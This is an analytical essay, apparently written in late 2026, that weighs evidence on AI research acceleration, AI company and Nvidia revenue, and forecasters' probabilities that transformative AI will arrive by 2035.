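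If labour and experiments matter equally to software research, and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Making research two to three times faster would therefore take four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the uplift in labour needed by now at around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold.

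Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about chips. A company whose researchers have become much more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If compute grows in proportion to AI's boost to labour, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect. Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives AI about 44% of the acceleration, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. The exact share is uncertain because he infers the extra compute from the company's incentives. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because chips used for experiments are a separate input.

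In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI caused the acceleration at all. The leading models' scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. The scores of Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, and then by a similar factor. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

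This fits METR's lower figure for all developers and its view that AI wasn't the only cause at first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that results from the public models alone could reflect a single jump, but those from unreleased models rule that out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9. In 2027, progress should stay fast but steady if the cause is a late benefit from reasoning training, and should become faster still if the cause is a strengthening feedback loop.

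AI's contribution could therefore be large or modest. The illustrative table below multiplies the increase in pace by the share due to AI.

| Overall pace | Share of the increase due to AI | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 80% | 1.7 times |
| 1.9 times | 45% | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 80% | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times | 45% | 1.2 times |

Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, so METR's findings contradict his forecast only under the readings in the top half of the table. METR's judgement still deserves considerable weight, because its staff saw the hidden evidence and, according to Mowshowitz, hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

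### The forecast of automated research in 2027

Lifland and colleagues adopted the highest of these readings, a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The reading put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Until then Kokotajlo had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, but within a week of METR's report the whole group thought 2027 likely. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028.

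They tried several methods.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in uplift from each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
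| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the existing model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

February 2027 is the least reliable date. It comes from runs that had a very low probability in the model, and the group couldn't work out why the model had been so wrong. The date moves later if the runs must also match a much smaller speed-up in May.

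The straight-line methods are more useful for judging Erdil's objection because they don't assume that AI will accelerate research any further. If they are right, a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 or 2028 without a software-only singularity. But most of the methods rely on data from one company, and several use METR's estimate or staff reports of uplift. If AI's true contribution is closer to 1.3, the methods could easily agree and still be wrong.

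### What remains of Erdil's argument

Erdil wrote that he didn't expect algorithmic progress to accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. That prediction looks wrong, because on METR's reading AI was the main cause of an acceleration that came before broad automation. Erdil was probably right that replacing a researcher is hard, but AI didn't have to replace researchers to speed up their work.

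The tenfold speed-up he doubted hasn't happened. By Cotra's figures, software progress is two to three times as fast as before. A stock of chips that triples every year takes more than seven months to double, so fast enough progress could stay within Erdil's limit on computing power and meet his definition even during an ordinary chip boom. By Cotra's rule, though, a tenfold speed-up with no extra growth in chips for experiments would need about a hundredfold increase in labour, and research could run short of experiments long before labour grew that much.

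Davidson (2026) reaches a similar view in *Updates from METR report*. He now thinks that more capable AI adds much more research labour than he had believed. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of experiments also rules out the strongest claims that computing power limits research, some of which economists had endorsed. But he always found it more plausible that the shortage would come later, and METR's results don't exclude that. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips, the results don't fully exclude the strongest claims either.

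Erdil's point about scale has not really been tested, because companies were still training larger models throughout 2026. METR found no bottleneck ahead, which is some evidence against his point, but that finding applies only to the next year, with the number of chips still growing.

Erdil's reasoning can be used to estimate roughly how far his 10% chance of a software-only singularity should move. Suppose the chance that messy work prevents the loop falls from 40% to 15%, the chance that experiments prevent it falls from 40% to 30%, and the chance that scale prevents it stays at 40%. The chance that all three objections fail then rises from about 22% to 36%. Halving that, as he did, gives 18%. The inputs are guesses, but they illustrate how the evidence could nearly double his estimate and still leave a software-only singularity unlikely. Davidson likewise became only moderately more confident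 that progress would keep accelerating after AI had fully automated AI research, though he became much more confident that full automation would come soon.

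## What revenue and everyday work showed in 2026

Erdil's forecast of when AI will automate remote work depends more on revenue than on his claims about research, and outsiders can check revenue every quarter. By late 2026 Nvidia's sales had grown about as fast as his fastest projection assumed, but the wider economy had changed very little.

### Nvidia and Erdil's three projections

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, an annual rate of $463 billion. The last figure Erdil had was $157 billion. The table extrapolates from that figure using each of his three methods. The top row uses his figure of seven to eight years to reach $20 trillion, and the middle row again assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

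| Projection from January 2025 | Annual rate in October 2026 | Annual rate in January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant percentage growth | $454–528 billion | $1.8–2.5 trillion |
| Growth slows 30% per doubling | about $450 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Straight line | $297 billion | $477 billion |
| Actual | $463 billion | |

Nvidia's revenue is far above the straight-line path, which would have reached the present level only in late 2028. The other two paths are still too close together to tell from the level of revenue which fits better, and they won't separate clearly until about 2028.

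The growth rate is more informative. Erdil took falling growth rates in Nvidia's quarterly reports as a sign of a coming slowdown, and for a while he was right. Between January and October 2025, revenue grew at an annual pace of 64%, down from 78% when he wrote. Over the next twelve months it grew by 103%. His preferred path makes the second doubling take 43% longer than the first, but so far the second has been faster. A slowdown may be near, since the company expected revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That would be a rise of 12%, after 20% in the quarter before.

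If Erdil is right about the 30% but the slowdown starts only now, from a pace of one doubling a year, Nvidia would reach $20 trillion in late 2040, about ten years earlier than if the slowdown had started in 2025. Delaying the slowdown by less than two years makes such a large difference because the slowdown compounds. Nvidia would reach the lower, illustrative threshold of $5 trillion in mid-2032.

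### What the AI companies earned

AI companies' sales are a better check on demand than chip purchases, because companies buy chips before they have earned anything with them. Most published sales figures are annualised, meaning that they extend recent revenue, often a single month's, over a full year. Epoch AI, which collects these reports in its *AI Companies* database, warns that no single figure in it is completely reliable.

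Anthropic's preparations for its share sale produced better data. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. At that slower rate, revenue would still grow more than fourfold in a year.

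The company also gave an annualised figure of $81 billion for the end of October. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, reports that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve months of subscriptions. Annualising the third quarter's revenue gives only $68 billion, mostly because sales rose throughout the period. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth will slow, perhaps sharply. It estimated that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found had broken its rules, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

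OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from leaks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its own target, partly because its latest model was poorly received. Rivals were gaining customers, so OpenAI's stall is weak evidence about total demand.

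Together, Anthropic and OpenAI were earning about $131 billion a year in late autumn. That total mixes two accounting methods. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only its own share. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through such platforms. The first three rows below use growth rates from You and Bye, and the last compares their August total with the autumn figures.

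| Period | Growth in combined revenue, as a yearly multiple | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| January to August 2026 | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| August to October 2026 | about 2.4 | 1.3 |

The autumn slowdown looks like what Erdil predicted, but it is milder than his 30% per doubling. The two companies' revenue doubled about three times between mid-2025 and autumn 2026. Under his rule, their growth rate would have fallen to about a third of its 2025 level. It fell to a little over half, a slowdown of about 17% per doubling. Measured from 2024, before the recent burst, the slowdown is about 5% per doubling. In the earlier Nvidia calculations, slowdowns of 10% and 20% gave waits of ten and fifteen years, so a rate in this range would put Erdil's threshold in the 2030s. The last row covers only three months and relies partly on a leak, so the rate could easily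 turn out higher.

The burst of growth in the first half of the year also shows how poorly a short trend predicts later growth. In July Wiblin calculated that if Anthropic's recent growth continued, its revenue would equal the world's current economic output in early 2028. He didn't offer this as a forecast, and growth had slowed greatly by September.

Wiblin refuted one doubt about these sales, that AI companies made them only by charging less than their costs. Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. That margin excludes the large additional costs of training and research, so a high margin on sales doesn't make the whole company profitable.

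### Who saw the revenue coming

Forecasts from before the burst were mostly too low, and some later ones were too high.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $15.7 billion | about $30 billion without xAI |
| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $71 billion |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
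| Todd | Leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | about $131 billion by late autumn |
| Wiblin, July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | over $200 billion | about $131 billion by late autumn |

The first row comes from Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024). Only seven people had answered, and they gave a one-in-four chance to a total above $29.8 billion, so the result was surprising but not absurd. The superforecasters' miss is more significant, because revenue passed their year-end figure five months early. Todd, who compiled the comparison, concedes that revenue is the one subject he may have been too optimistic about, though the result could still fall within his range.

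*AI 2027* forecast too little revenue. In the scenario, the leading company earns about half of what Anthropic actually earned in September 2026, even though the world is by then close to automated AI research. High revenue can evidently arrive before the abilities that produce it in the scenario. That supports Erdil's warning that people will pay a lot for things that don't transform the economy, though he too had expected revenue to grow more slowly.

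Epoch AI did better by simply extending each company's revenue trend. Early in 2026, Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. At those rates, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in the middle of the year. It had done so by the end of July, with about $65 billion against a little over $40 billion for OpenAI.

### Besiroglu's $500 billion

Besiroglu had told Patel that $500 billion in revenue at OpenAI would change his mind but $100 billion wouldn't. He gave the lower figure perhaps a 40% chance.

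OpenAI's revenue is only half the lower figure. If revenue at any leading AI company counts, Anthropic's is about four-fifths of that figure, and the two companies' combined revenue passed it in July. By Besiroglu's standard, then, revenue in 2026 gave no reason to change his date by much.

He didn't attach a year to either amount, but the timing matters. Someone who gives an event a 40% chance shouldn't be amazed when it happens, but AI companies that reach $100 billion in 2026 are on a very different course from ones that reach it in 2035. The higher amount, $500 billion, could also come fairly soon. The two companies' combined revenue would reach it in mid-2028 at the autumn's pace, or in the second half of 2027 at the 2025 pace. A single company would take longer.

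In the same interview, Erdil also predicted that AI would be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, which was a little too optimistic. He said he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical idea of even slight interest to a mathematician, not even a curiosity fit for a Sunday magazine. That is no longer true of AI, which solved open problems in 2026. Solving an open problem is different from inventing a concept, but it meets the low standard he set.

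### Revenue per chip

Erdil's most successful prediction, which few people discuss, was that the AI industry's annual revenue per H100-equivalent chip would not rise dramatically from its 2025 level of about $10,000 before AI had automated much of the economy.

Nvidia's data-centre chips were equivalent to about 4 million H100s at the end of 2024. If that stock tripled every year, as Wiblin says the world's available computing power has been doing, it had reached about 21 million by June 2026. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research group Exponential View that the generative AI industry was then earning $175 billion a year, which gives a rough updated figure of $8,400 a year per H100-equivalent.

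The inputs are too rough to show a real difference between $8,400 and $10,000. AI became far more capable in those eighteen months, but nearly all the extra revenue came from running more chips. Many of the chips were used for training or research, which may hide a rise in revenue from each of the others. The rising price of renting an H100 suggests that buyers thought each chip had become more useful.

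Even if revenue per chip stays at $8,400, the industry could earn $20 trillion without a long wait. It would need about 2.4 billion H100-equivalents, 114 times as many as it had in June. That would take a little over four years if the number of chips tripled every year, and about nine if it grew 1.7-fold a year, roughly the pace once AI can no longer take chips from other uses. This part of Erdil's case therefore depends on how fast the supply of chips grows.

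Computing power was already in short supply in 2026. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan reports that the company blamed this mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing power under long contracts. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

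Price cuts have hurt revenue less. Price reductions and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

### The wider economy

Todd, who reviewed eighteen months of forecasts in October 2026, found that AI had had no large effect on GDP or employment. He had not expected one by then, and neither had most other forecasters.

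Use at work is growing from a low base. At the end of 2025, people were using AI to help with 5.7% of work tasks, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. Todd thinks his forecast of 12% by 2027 could still come true. Both figures count tasks in which AI assists someone, so the share it does alone must be smaller. Businesses are also buying more. Ehsan reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, but five customers still provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

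Such fast growth hardly shows in the national accounts because the sums are small relative to the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic added about $100 billion to their annual revenue between the start of 2026 and the autumn. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so even if Americans had paid all the added revenue and every dollar were new output, it would add about a third of a percentage point to growth. Erdil's milestone of 5% growth would require AI to add 2.5 to 3 points a year, two years in a row. The comparison leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, and the building of data centres, which raises measured output whether or not the AI proves useful.

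Slow economic change is consistent with Erdil's forecast, which had a median date of around 2060 for 5% growth when he gave it. But it doesn't favour his view over that of people who forecast early dates, because they expect AI to transform AI research first and so would also expect little effect on GDP in 2026. Slow change also fits Acemoglu's forecast that AI would add very little to output over ten years. It counts against the forecast that AI would transform ordinary business within two or three years of ChatGPT, but hardly anyone in this debate predicted that.

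### Shops, cafés and offices

There are few good tests of whether AI can do a whole job, and Wiblin describes several experiments that try to provide one. In two of them, AI managers run real businesses, a shop and a café, and deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. In another, called the AI Village, agents organise live events. Others put a model in charge of a simulated vending-machine business. As of July 2026, he judged that AI still struggled to run a business.

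These experiments are odd but useful. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, whereas a manager has to notice what needs doing and may not learn for weeks whether a decision was good. Managing a shop through messages and forms is also largely remote work, which Erdil's forecast covers. But a café is a single case with no agreed way to score it. People can learn from it that a model fails, but they can't measure a rate of improvement and use it to project a date. Nobody knows how much better the models of late 2026 would do.

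The Remote Labor Index and the trial at Epoch's office cover more tasks, and both support Wiblin's verdict. Scores are rising fast on the index and are already fairly high in the trial, but neither set of scores is near the level at which an employer could do without people.

Reliability explains part of the gap. METR's usual time horizon requires success only half the time. An employer who wants to dismiss the whole staff needs success nearly every time, and Wiblin thinks reaching that level would take several more doublings of the time horizon. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, three would take a year and six would take two. But that pace comes from software tasks, and no comparable trend exists for work such as running a café.

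### Why the same year suits both sides

People who expect early arrival can point to revenue that beat almost every forecast, from customers who pay more than the service costs to run. But the economy looks much as it did and AI managers can't yet run a shop, as people who expect a later date can point out. The two sets of evidence are compatible, because a software company can spend millions on coding agents while most firms carry on as before.

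Future revenue depends on why revenue rose. You and Bye distinguish progress, in which better models can do more things, from diffusion, in which more customers start using what models can already do. Diffusion slows after a few years as the market fills. They suggest much of the burst of growth in 2026 may have come from the arrival of useful coding agents.

OpenAI's revenue is a precedent for this. It was about $28 million in 2022 and reached an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023 thanks to ChatGPT, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Revenue from coding agents may follow the same curve. Another burst of growth would then require a new ability, such as managing large projects or doing office work outside software. This is close to Besiroglu's view that AI gains major abilities one at a time, with a wait before each.

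However, his view implied longer lulls than revenue has shown. ChatGPT and useful coding agents came about three years apart, as his count would suggest, but revenue kept growing quickly in between, tripling even in the slowest full year. If the lulls are that mild, a forecaster can accept that AI advances in steps and still expect revenue to reach trillions of dollars in the early 2030s. You and Bye calculate that if AI revenue tripled every year, it would be as large as today's world economy in about six years. They call that extrapolation very naive, and use it to argue that within six years either growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the economy.

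Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett gave these dates in spring 2025, before any of this happened, and the figures alone don't show what dates they would give now. Under Erdil's own method, the revenue figures imply an earlier date than 2045, because the slowdown he assumed came late and has so far been weak. The tests of messy work support his date better than revenue does.

If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales triple again from August 2026, they will reach about $315 billion by August 2027. That would require somewhat faster growth than the companies had in the autumn. You and Bye think that if the two companies pass $300 billion by then, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models stop improving that month.

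## How much chance each forecast gives to arrival by 2035

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040, five years earlier than his median in April 2025. Besiroglu's and Ord's medians are also after 2035, so all three think arrival by the end of 2035 is less likely than not. The exact chance depends on how widely each of them spreads the probability across the years.

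### What a late median implies

The simplest assumption is that the chance of arrival is the same every year for as long as AI hasn't arrived. Half the probability is then left after one median wait and a quarter after two. For a median wait of M years,

chance within t years = 1 − 2^(−t/M)

With a 20-year median, the chance of arrival within ten years is 29%, close to the 30% that Erdil stated in April 2025. With a 30-year median, it is 21%.

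Someone who thinks several hard problems must be solved first might expect the yearly chance to start near zero and rise in proportion to the time elapsed. The formula becomes

chance within t years = 1 − 2^(−(t/M)²)

and a 30-year median gives only 7% within ten years.

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, so the 80% interval extends by the same factor on each side of the median. A forecaster with a 30-year median and an interval from 10 to 90 years, a factor of three each way, gives a 10% chance of arrival within ten years. A more confident forecaster with the same median and an interval from 15 to 60 years gives about 2%, and a less confident one with an interval from 5 to 180 years gives 22%.

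| Median wait | Constant yearly chance | Lognormal, factor of three each way | Yearly chance rises with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 29% | 21% | 16% |
| 30 years | 21% | 10% | 7% |
| 40 years | 16% | 5% | 4% |

(Chance of arrival within ten years.)

If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, the median must be about 66 years away for the ten-year chance to fall below 10%, but if the yearly chance rises with time, 26 years is enough. So we can't tell from a median in the 2050s alone whether a forecaster gives arrival by 2035 a serious chance.

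### Which shape forecasters have used

A few forecasters have published both a median and the chance of arrival by some earlier date, so their figures can be compared with the curves. Lifland's figures come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the 2023 figures from *AI Timelines*.

| Forecast | Median wait | Earlier deadline | Constant yearly chance | Rising yearly chance | What the forecaster gave |
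|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, 2021 | 40 years | 15 years | 23% | 9% | more than 10% |
| Lifland, July 2022 | 28 years | 14 years | 29% | 16% | about 20% |
| Erdil, November 2023 | 40 years | 4 years | 7% | 1% | 6% |
| Cotra, November 2023 | 13 years | 4 years | 19% | 6% | 20% |
| Erdil, April 2025 | 20 years | 10 years | 29% | 16% | 30% |

Erdil's and Cotra's forecasts are very close to the constant-chance curve. Lifland's 2022 forecast is between the two curves, and his 2021 forecast is too imprecise to place. All three seem to have given arrival in the early years more than a negligible chance, even with a median 40 years away. But five forecasts by three people are little evidence for choosing a curve, so it is better to use a forecaster's own percentages where they exist.

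### The forecasts compared

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median | Chance by the end of 2035 | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | March 2025 | Economic growth above 5% a year | about 2060 | – | no basis for a figure |
| Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | about 2045 | about 30% | stated, for ten years |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | about 35% | inferred |
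| Besiroglu | Spring 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 2040 or 2041 | 37–41% | inferred |
| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | about 40% | inferred |
| Metaculus users | About January 2026 | Strong AGI | November 2033 | over 50% | inferred |
| Lifland | January 2026 | TED-AI | January 2035 | just over 50% | inferred |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | TED-AI | 2030 | about 73% | inferred |
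| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2029 | at least 80% | stated, for January 2035 |
| Halstead | August 2026 | TED-AI | – | at least 30% | inferred |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 | over 50% | inferred |

Every forecast in the table except the growth forecast gives a chance well above 10%. The forecasts can't be ranked against each other because their milestones differ. Halstead's 80% is for an Automated Coder, which falls short of transformative AI.

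Most of the inferred figures come from drawing a straight line between the two nearest probabilities the forecaster gave. Ord's Forethought essay, for example, gives a 20% chance of arrival within five years (by March 2031), and its probability reaches 50% in 2038. A straight line between those points gives about 40% by the end of 2035.

The exact cutoff hardly matters for Kokotajlo's forecast. His chances by presidential term add up to 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037, so his chance of arrival by the end of 2035 must lie between those figures.

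Besiroglu stated no percentage, but he told Patel to "shade" Erdil's predictions by five years or by 20%, so it seems fair to shift Erdil's whole curve. Erdil gave a 30% chance of arrival within ten years and 50% within twenty. Assuming a straight line between those points, moving the curve five years earlier gives 41% by the end of 2035, and shortening every wait by a fifth gives 37%. Besiroglu's remark was offhand, and he may not have meant it to apply to the early part of the curve.

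Only the median is safe to use for Lifland and the Metaculus users. Both medians fall before the end of 2035, so the chance of arrival by then is above one half in both forecasts.

The Automated Coder percentages for Halstead come from the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which also describes how he got from that milestone to TED-AI. For each simulation, he randomly chose a cap of two, five or ten years on the time between the two milestones, or no cap. He gives a 60% chance to an Automated Coder by January 2030. If one arrives by then, TED-AI must follow by January 2035 in the half of the simulations with a cap of two or five years. Those simulations alone give TED-AI a 30% chance of arriving by January 2035, and the total must be higher because many simulations would reach TED-AI by then even without a cap.

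The AI Futures Project's August and January figures are out of date. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so the chance by 2035 must be at least as high.

### Erdil's and Patel's new dates

Erdil's latest forecast comes from the November conversation with Kokotajlo, when Erdil was working at Google DeepMind. The two agreed on more than Patel had expected, but they differed mainly on the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel summarized Erdil's estimate as around 20% and Kokotajlo's as above 50%. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave a 10 to 20% chance of a software-only singularity over the next three years.

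Drawing a straight line from each end of that range to 50% in 2040 gives 33 to 38% at the end of 2035. Erdil's actual figure could be lower if he thinks little would happen in the early 2030s if the explosion hasn't come by then. It could hardly be below 10%, since the explosion alone accounts for that much. The summary doesn't define "full automation". If Erdil meant to include physical work, his chance for remote work by 2035 should be higher.

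In April 2025 he gave about a 10% chance to a software-only singularity within a decade, though he defined it more strictly then. He now gives the idea at least as much chance within three years. He expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam in 2027, which is roughly the test that Besiroglu said would substantially change his mind. He also expects AI to control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

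Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between 20% and just over 50% is not huge. These are odds of one to four and about one to one, so evidence four times as likely under Kokotajlo's view as under Erdil's would close the gap. Both thought society needs a plan at either figure.

Patel has moved further and faster than Erdil. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that early in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 plausible. He gives no percentage, so "over 50%" is only an interpretation of the word "expect".

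He changed his mind largely because of mathematics. AI has solved famous problems there without showing that it can ask deep questions or open new fields, which mathematicians value most. He argues that AI companies instead want to know whether a new training recipe works and care little about theory, so tireless work on well-defined problems should be worth more in their research than in mathematics. The argument is good for experiments that are cheap to run and easy to score, but it doesn't address Erdil's point that the most important improvements may show up only in very large experiments.

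### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed no deliberate slowdown. Its members hadn't agreed on this before, so Lifland's and Kokotajlo's January dates may rest on different assumptions.

A forecast of this kind is conditional. To get from it to the chance that AI will actually arrive, a reader has to add the chance of a deliberate halt:

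chance of arrival = (chance of no halt × chance of arrival without one) + (chance of a halt × chance of arrival despite it)

Suppose any halt would certainly last until after 2035. Someone who gives arrival by 2035 a 40% chance without a halt would then have to think a halt 75% likely for the overall chance to drop to 10%. Someone who gives it 73%, as Kokotajlo did early in the year, would have to think a halt about 86% likely.

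Those numbers would be hard to meet, and a real halt would also have to start before the AI existed, which could mean within a year on the group's November forecast. It would then have to last until the end of 2035 without a company or country breaking it. A forecaster who expected governments to manage this could still put the chance of arrival by 2035 below 10% without disagreeing with anyone about the technology.

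Lifland and colleagues call for companies to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They forecast automated research in 2027 but hope to prevent it. If they succeed, nobody could fairly count the forecast as a failed prediction.

Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, also assuming no slowdown (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says the dates will be later if companies or governments act together to limit progress. He advises against any plan that fails if the crucial events don't come in 2027.

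Erdil and Ord give their percentages without this condition. If their figures already include some chance of a halt, their views of the technology are slightly closer to the AI Futures Project's than they appear in the table.

### Who gives less than ten percent

Nobody in this community appears to have stated a chance below 10% for TED-AI, full automation of remote work, or anything similar by 2035. Erdil's April 2025 median is at or near the late end of FutureSearch's chart of fifteen forecasts, which ends in 2046, and he gave a 30% chance of arrival by 2035.

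The forecast closest to the 10% threshold is Lifland's from 2021. His view was roughly that transformative AI had "more than a 10% chance" of arriving by 2036 and an even chance by 2060. Other forecasts were further above the threshold than their dates suggested. According to the Forethought essay, Metaculus users once expected to wait about 50 years for AGI. If the chance is the same every year, that still implies a 13% chance of arrival in the first ten years.

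The growth milestone is the one whose chance of arrival by 2035 could most easily fall below the threshold. In their March 2025 debate, Erdil and Barnett gave medians for growth above 5% a year, but Erdil gave no other percentiles. His 35-year median implies a 19% chance by the end of 2035 if the yearly chance is constant and 6% if it rises with time. These results fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the table leaves his entry blank. To meet the milestone by then, fast growth would have to start by the beginning of 2034 and last two years. If Erdil still expects growth to follow full automation by about five years, his new date of 2040 for automation moves growth to around 2045, and the same two assumptions give 29% and 15%. Those figures are probably a better guide to his present view, but they combine a date from 2026 with a lag from 2025.

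Lower figures are easier to find outside the community. Erdil writes that the economist William Nordhaus thinks AI that transforms the world might be more than 100 years away. If 100 years is treated as a median and the yearly chance of arrival is constant, the chance of arrival by the end of 2035 is about 7%. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics that gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines able to take over every occupation. Under the same assumption, the first date implies a chance of about 30% by the end of 2035 and the second about 9%. However, answers to such surveys depend heavily on wording.

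### Whether the wide range is only caution

A sceptic could accept the arithmetic but distrust the percentages, because they may only reflect a habit of never ruling anything out. These forecasters admire uncertainty in one another, and some of them, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, have widened their ranges by hand. Ord thinks everyone should have a curve of roughly the same shape as his. A 20 or 30% chance by 2035 would be a poor reason to prepare if it came only from that habit.

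For forecasters with early medians, though, caution has mostly lowered the chance of arrival by 2035. Halstead and Lifland both expect an Automated Coder later than the dates their models produce. Besides habit, the late tail reflects an expected slowdown in the growth of chips and staff. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters explained in a reply to a reader that both are likely to grow more slowly further into the future, so the same amount of remaining progress takes more years.

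The objection has more force against Erdil and Ord, because their medians fall after 2035 and their wide ranges give the earlier years a substantial chance. If Ord kept his median and narrowed his range on a lognormal curve, he would have to be 80% sure that transformative AI will arrive between 2036 and about 2041 to get below 10% by the end of 2035. Erdil, with his new median, would have to be 80% sure that it will arrive between 2036 and about 2047. Nobody in this debate has evidence that could support such precision. Erdil's original 30% was his estimate for the case in which AI revenue growth doesn't slow, so it didn't come from widening a curve.

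The best reply to the sceptic is that AI progress has repeatedly surprised forecasters. If the AI Futures Project read METR's report correctly, the project's own model gave too narrow a range even for three months ahead. Todd found the same kind of error in most groups' forecasts over eighteen months. Forecasters would have done well if they had taken whatever the heads of AI companies predicted for the next six months and allowed six to eighteen months for it.

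Forecasters can also be too quick to discount early dates. Lifland did so in 2021, on the general principle that people who work on AI safety are biased or selected towards them. He then had to move his median almost thirty years earlier, partly because AI passed tests faster than he had expected.

Most of these checks concern benchmarks, revenue and the pace of research over a year or two. Forecasters can underestimate all three and still be right that the last obstacles will take decades. The record gives good grounds for thinking that past ranges were too narrow on the early side, but it can't show whether the right probability for arrival by 2035 is 20% or 40%. The differences of a few points between Erdil, Besiroglu and Ord are too small to mean anything.
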